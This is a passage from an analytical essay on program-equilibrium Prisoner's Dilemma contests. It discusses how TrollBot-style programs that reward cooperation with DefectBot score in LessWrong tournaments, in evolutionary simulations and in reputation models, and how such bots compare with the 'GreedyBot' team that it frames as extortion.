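With the usual payoffs, this condition becomes 2j > c, so the player only needs more than half as many JusticeBots as CooperateBots. The participant's condition, j > c, is correct for a player that also cooperates with the JusticeBots. With three CooperateBots, two JusticeBots would have been enough for a player that exploited them, while a player that returned their cooperation would have needed four.

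Quinn's program followed the exploiter's policy. It cooperated with the CooperateBots to trick programs like Watson Ladd's, which rewarded this. Compared with selbram's program, it gave up 3 points against the three CooperateBots. It still averaged 0.93 more overall, so it must have gained about 3.9 points in other matches. The two programs' code differed in other ways that opponents may have reacted to, so JusticeBots may not account for all the gain.

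The people who submitted CooperateBots did worse with a similar guess. One of them had simulated many of the strategies people were discussing in the comments, and CooperateBot ranked fairly high because so many of those strategies checked how an opponent treated CooperateBot. The programs people submitted were simpler and defected more.

One entry, submitted under the name caa, came closer to TrollBot. According to a fellow entrant, who couldn't see why anybody would want to do this, the program copied its opponent's move against DefectBot once it had established that the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes some programs transcribed from this contest. It also studies a program that matches the entrant's description, OBot, which cooperates only with opponents that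 cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

So one of 21 people seems to have written a program that rewarded cooperation with a defector. It averaged 31.06 points in the reruns, the eighth-best score. This is some evidence against Barasz and colleagues' guess, though some people discussing the contest had already read about their programs, so the entries weren't entirely independent of their work. One such program also wasn't enough to make cooperating with DefectBot worthwhile. A player that treated all unconditional cooperators alike, and all unconditional defectors alike, would have given up 3 points to the CooperateBots and 1 to selbram's program, and could have gained at most 2 from caa's.

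LessWrong held another contest in 2014, and during the preparations a participant tried out a program called trollBot. The organiser, tetronian2, had changed the rules so that the game was repeated and programs could run each other but couldn't read each other's source code. A program could still have performed TrollBot's test by running its opponent against DefectBot and watching what the opponent did.

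But the program called trollBot didn't base its move on how its opponent would treat DefectBot. It simulated the opponent against a program called MirrorBot, then defected if the opponent cooperated in the simulation and cooperated if it defected.

In the first round of trial runs against the sample programs, trollBot averaged 1,575 points, just behind DefectBot's 1,604 and more than 100 ahead of the next program. Participants found that trollBot cooperated when a simulation ran out of time, although its author had meant it to defect, and that the contest's timer mishandled simulations inside other simulations. The advantage disappeared when the author corrected trollBot's error. The 2014 program is therefore no evidence that TrollBots arise or that they do well.

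### What a TrollBot earns for its author

DefectBot scores 3 points against a player that cooperates with it. Against the same player, TrollBot scores 2 points if the player cooperates and none if the player defects. An author who expects to meet such players therefore does better to enter DefectBot than TrollBot. TrollBot defects against players that defect against DefectBot, so the two programs usually score the same against them.

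TrollBot can do better than DefectBot only against a program that defects against DefectBot but cooperates with TrollBot, such as JusticeBot. JusticeBot cooperates with TrollBot because TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot. But JusticeBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against JusticeBot and gets 3 points. An author would have this reason to enter TrollBot only if they expected many JusticeBots, and even then a program written to exploit JusticeBot could do so without giving points to anyone else.

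The calculation changes if one person owns both a DefectBot and a TrollBot. Suppose they meet a player that exploits TrollBot whenever it can.

| | Player's total | DefectBot | TrollBot | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates with DefectBot | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Player defects against DefectBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the player cooperates with DefectBot, the player and the owner each gain a net point. The owner loses one point through TrollBot, but gains two through DefectBot.

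The pair is still not the best choice for an owner who cares about total points and meets players willing to cooperate. Two FairBots would earn 4 points for the owner and 4 for the player. The pair makes more sense for an owner who wants one of the two programs to win a contest and doesn't mind how the other does.

Suppose ten players all cooperate with one another in a contest where each program plays every other program once. If an owner adds one DefectBot and one TrollBot, the final scores depend on how the ten players play against DefectBot.

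| | Each of the ten players | DefectBot | TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten defect against DefectBot | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| All ten cooperate with DefectBot | 21 | 31 | 1 |

Each player gains a point by cooperating with DefectBot, but DefectBot wins the contest because it gains from all ten players, while each player gets only its own reward from TrollBot. A single player can't prevent this by defecting against DefectBot. It would score 20, the other nine would score 21, and DefectBot would still win with 29. At least six of the ten would have to defect before DefectBot fell behind the players that cooperated with it.

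So the best policy for scoring points can be a bad one for winning, even when everyone has counted the TrollBots correctly. It also means that a contest with a single prize and several entries per person gives people a reason to write TrollBots.

A team from the University of Southampton used the same general idea in 2004, at a contest marking the twentieth anniversary of *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the book in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod described his tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The team entered 60 programs. The programs couldn't read source code, so they recognised each other by playing a fixed series of moves at the start of a match. One then always cooperated and the other always defected, which gave the defector as many points as possible. They defected against anyone else's program. Southampton took the first three places, while many of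 its cooperating programs finished near the bottom.

Southampton's helpers gave points directly to their teammates. A TrollBot gets outsiders to give the points instead, so one TrollBot can in principle do what took Southampton dozens of helpers. But this works only if the outsiders can read the TrollBot's code and choose to cooperate with DefectBot, whereas Southampton's method didn't depend on outsiders.

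The 2013 contest on LessWrong ruled out teams by allowing each person to contribute to only one entry. A participant pointed out that without this rule, the winner might simply be whoever submitted the most copies of CliqueBot. The rule also removed the best reason for entering a TrollBot, so it isn't surprising that the closest thing to one seems to have had no clear purpose.

### Reputations that reward helping anyone

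People can unintentionally reward someone for helping a defector if they notice who helps but not who receives the help.

*Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models a population in which each person has a public score that rises by one whenever they help somebody and falls by one whenever they refuse. Others help only people whose scores are high enough. The change in score doesn't depend on who needs the help, so a person gains a point even for helping a known defector and loses one for refusing.

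With the usual payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's score by 1 point and raises the opponent's by 2, whatever the opponent does. Each later act of help from an observer is therefore worth 2 points to the player, so helping a defector is worthwhile if it raises the expected number of such acts by more than a half. The TrollBot threshold has the same form, because the gain from exploiting one TrollBot offsets the loss from cooperating with two DefectBots.

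Unlike TrollBot, an observer who uses image scores has seen what the helper did, so the help causes the later reward, which is why CDT recommends helping. The observer also values any help, while TrollBot checks only what a player does to DefectBot. A person can usually build up a good score by helping cooperative people, and has to help defectors only when refusing would lower the score too much.

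Image scoring is flawed because someone who refuses to help a defector, perhaps to punish them, looks just like someone who refuses to help anybody. The economist Robert Sugden had earlier described a rule called standing, which avoids this problem. Under this rule, a person in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing their good standing, so helping a defector brings no advantage over refusing.

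An even stricter rule, called stern judging, lowers the reputation of anyone who helps a person with a bad reputation, much as PrudentBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. Whether a society contains something like TrollBots or PrudentBots can therefore depend on which rule people use to judge one another.

Experiments suggest that people don't consistently follow one rule. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, put students in groups of seven and told one member of each group never to help. If people judged by standing, they wouldn't hold it against someone who refused to help that player. The researchers concluded that the students' choices fitted image scoring better. Standing also takes more effort to apply, because an observer has to remember the reputation of the person who was refused.

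*Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) found that people cooperated more when they learned both what a partner had last done and how that partner's own previous partner had behaved than when they learned only the first. One would expect this if some of them excused a refusal to help an unhelpful person. It doesn't show that they also condemned people who helped defectors, which stern judging would require.

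People probably do sometimes reward others for helping defectors, mostly because they know too little about who received the help. These rewards should become rarer as observers learn more. A program that can read all of an opponent's code doesn't have this limitation, so if it rewards cooperation with DefectBot, its author wrote it to do so, deliberately or by mistake.

### Which programs spread

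A TrollBot written for no good reason could still become common if it scored well. Duclaux and colleagues studied which programs score well. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and began with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, OBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot. DupocBot is a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. Despite its name, TitForTatBot plays a single round and follows JusticeBot's rule, cooperating with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot.

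They worked out the result of every match and then simulated populations in which programs meet at random. A program's share of the population grows when it scores above average and shrinks when it scores below. They started 1,000 populations with randomly chosen shares, and all of them ended in full cooperation.

| Programs left at the end | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
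| DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DupocBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DupocBot | 7 |

JusticeBot's rule survived in 985 populations, while OBot, the program nearest to TrollBot, survived in none. This supports half of what Barasz and colleagues expected, since a program that looks at how its opponent treats a third party can do well.

OBot's scores against the three survivors explain why. It gets 2 points from CooperateBot. It gets 3 from TitForTatBot, which cooperates because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, while OBot defects. It gets nothing from DupocBot, because both defect. The survivors all cooperate with each other for 2 points. OBot can therefore grow only if TitForTatBots outnumber DupocBots by more than two to one, since it gains 1 extra point against each TitForTatBot but loses 2 against each DupocBot. A plain TrollBot would get the same scores against these three programs,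 so the same limit applies.

OBot appears in some of the game's other equilibria, although none of the simulated populations reached them. In one group, both players use DefectBot, or mix it with OBot, and everybody defects. OBot's share can't exceed one third. If it did, CooperateBot could enter and gain, because it gets 2 points from each OBot and loses 1 to each DefectBot.

Suppose OBots pass one third of such a population and CooperateBots begin to spread. An OBot gets 2 points from meeting a CooperateBot, while a DefectBot gets 3. OBots and DefectBots get nothing from meeting their own kind or each other. DefectBots therefore multiply faster, and OBots' share of the two groups' combined number falls for as long as there are CooperateBots to exploit. In this case, players that give in increase the number of defectors more than the number of programs that reward them for giving in, which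 undermines the reason to do so.

The same happens to TrollBot, and it happens faster if players exploit TrollBot, which then loses a point in each match. JusticeBots could reverse the result, since they cooperate with OBot and TrollBot but defect against DefectBot.

Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much the programs could find out about one another. In this version, a program can only assign probabilities to the opponents it might be facing. It cooperates if the total probability of those it would normally cooperate with is high enough. The researchers call the required probability the program's caution. They measure transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the available information removes.

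With a caution of 0.8 and information about opponents' behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. A caution of 0.5 lowered the threshold to 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges they cycled instead, but OBot wasn't among the programs that kept returning.

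Less transparency doesn't seem to help TrollBot, because a program that can't determine how its opponent would treat DefectBot can't reliably reward that opponent for cooperating with DefectBot.

These results depend on which programs were in the population. Duclaux and colleagues tried three other sets, and OBot was not part of a fully cooperative equilibrium in any of them. One set added two programs that they call trolls, but these aren't TrollBots. Each defects only against one particular program, which it recognises by its code, and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot. With both present, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. Two of the original match results also depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. If the researchers assumed the wrong answer, the figure for the original eight programs falls from 100% to 95.9%.

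A larger limitation is that no new kind of program ever enters the simulated populations. The simulations show what happens to OBots that already exist, but they don't include programmers who might notice that players give in and write a program to exploit this.

### Threats, offers and new TrollBots

An author who wanted to profit from players that give in wouldn't choose the original TrollBot, because players can exploit it. A better choice would be a program that also demands cooperation for itself. Call it GreedyBot:

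```
GreedyBot(X): if PA ⊢ [X(DefectBot) = C] and PA ⊢ [X(GreedyBot) = C] then return C, else return D
```

No player can exploit GreedyBot, for the same reason that none can exploit FairBot. Suppose somebody can enter three programs. We can compare the points each one earns from a single player, using the usual payoffs.

| Owner's programs | What the player does | Player's total | Owner's total |
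|---|---|---|---|
| Three FairBots | Cooperates with all three | 6 | 6 |
| One DefectBot and two GreedyBots | Cooperates with all three | 4 | 7 |
| One DefectBot and two GreedyBots | Defects against all three | 3 | 3 |
| Three DefectBots | Defects against all three | 3 | 3 |

Once the owner has entered a DefectBot and two GreedyBots, the player does better by giving in, with 4 points instead of 3. The owner then gets 7, which is more than three FairBots would have earned. If the player refuses, the owner gets only 3. Let p be the probability that a player gives in. The owner should prefer this team to three FairBots when

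7p + 3(1 − p) > 6,

which means that p must be above 3/4. An owner whose only alternative was to enter three DefectBots would gain from any player that gave in, however rare such players were.

A reputation for giving in can therefore attract these teams, and a reputation for refusing can deter them, but only if authors know about it when they write their programs. Neither contest on LessWrong tested this, because authors had to submit their programs without seeing the others. The participant who announced a JusticeBot was trying to influence other people's policies, but as the joke that it might do the opposite shows, such an announcement gives others little reason to change their policies if they can't see the code.

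To decide whether to give in, the player must count the teams that its policy attracts. Suppose *a* teams will appear whatever the player does, and another *b* will replace sets of three FairBots if authors expect the player to give in. A player that gives in gets 4 points from every team, or 4(*a* + *b*) in total. A player that refuses gets 3 from each of the *a* teams and 6 from each of the *b* sets of FairBots, or 3*a* + 6*b*. Giving in is better only when *a* > 2*b*. If half of the teams are there because of the player's policy, the player should refuse, even though giving in to a team that is already there earns one more point than refusing it.

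If the new teams instead replace sets of three DefectBots, giving in is worthwhile however many teams it attracts, because the player gets 4 points from each team and would have got 3 from each set.

Whether the team is a threat or an offer depends on what its owner would otherwise have entered. Compared with three DefectBots, the team offers the player an extra point. Compared with three FairBots, it takes 2 points away from a player that gives in and 3 from one that doesn't. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone who makes a promise loses something when it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat loses something when it fails. If the player refuses, an owner who would otherwise have entered FairBots gets 3 points instead of 6, while an owner who would otherwise have entered DefectBots loses nothing.

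The original TrollBot is closer to a promise. If the player refuses to cooperate with DefectBot, TrollBot defects, which is the better move for it in that match anyway. If the player does cooperate with DefectBot, TrollBot gives up a point by cooperating in return. If the player then exploits TrollBot, the owner of a DefectBot and a TrollBot gets 3 points from that player, while two FairBots would have earned 4. So players that cooperate with DefectBot and exploit TrollBot don't give people who submit FairBots a reason to switch.

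It seems sensible to accept offers and refuse threats, much as a player may hold out against an extortioner that could still change its terms, but telling them apart requires knowing what the program's author would otherwise have entered. The player can learn from a GreedyBot's code exactly what it will do, but the code is the same whether its author would otherwise have written a FairBot or a DefectBot. The player has to judge that from other evidence, such as how many programs each person may enter, whether the prize is for total points or for first place, and how common FairBots were before anyone began rewarding DefectBots.
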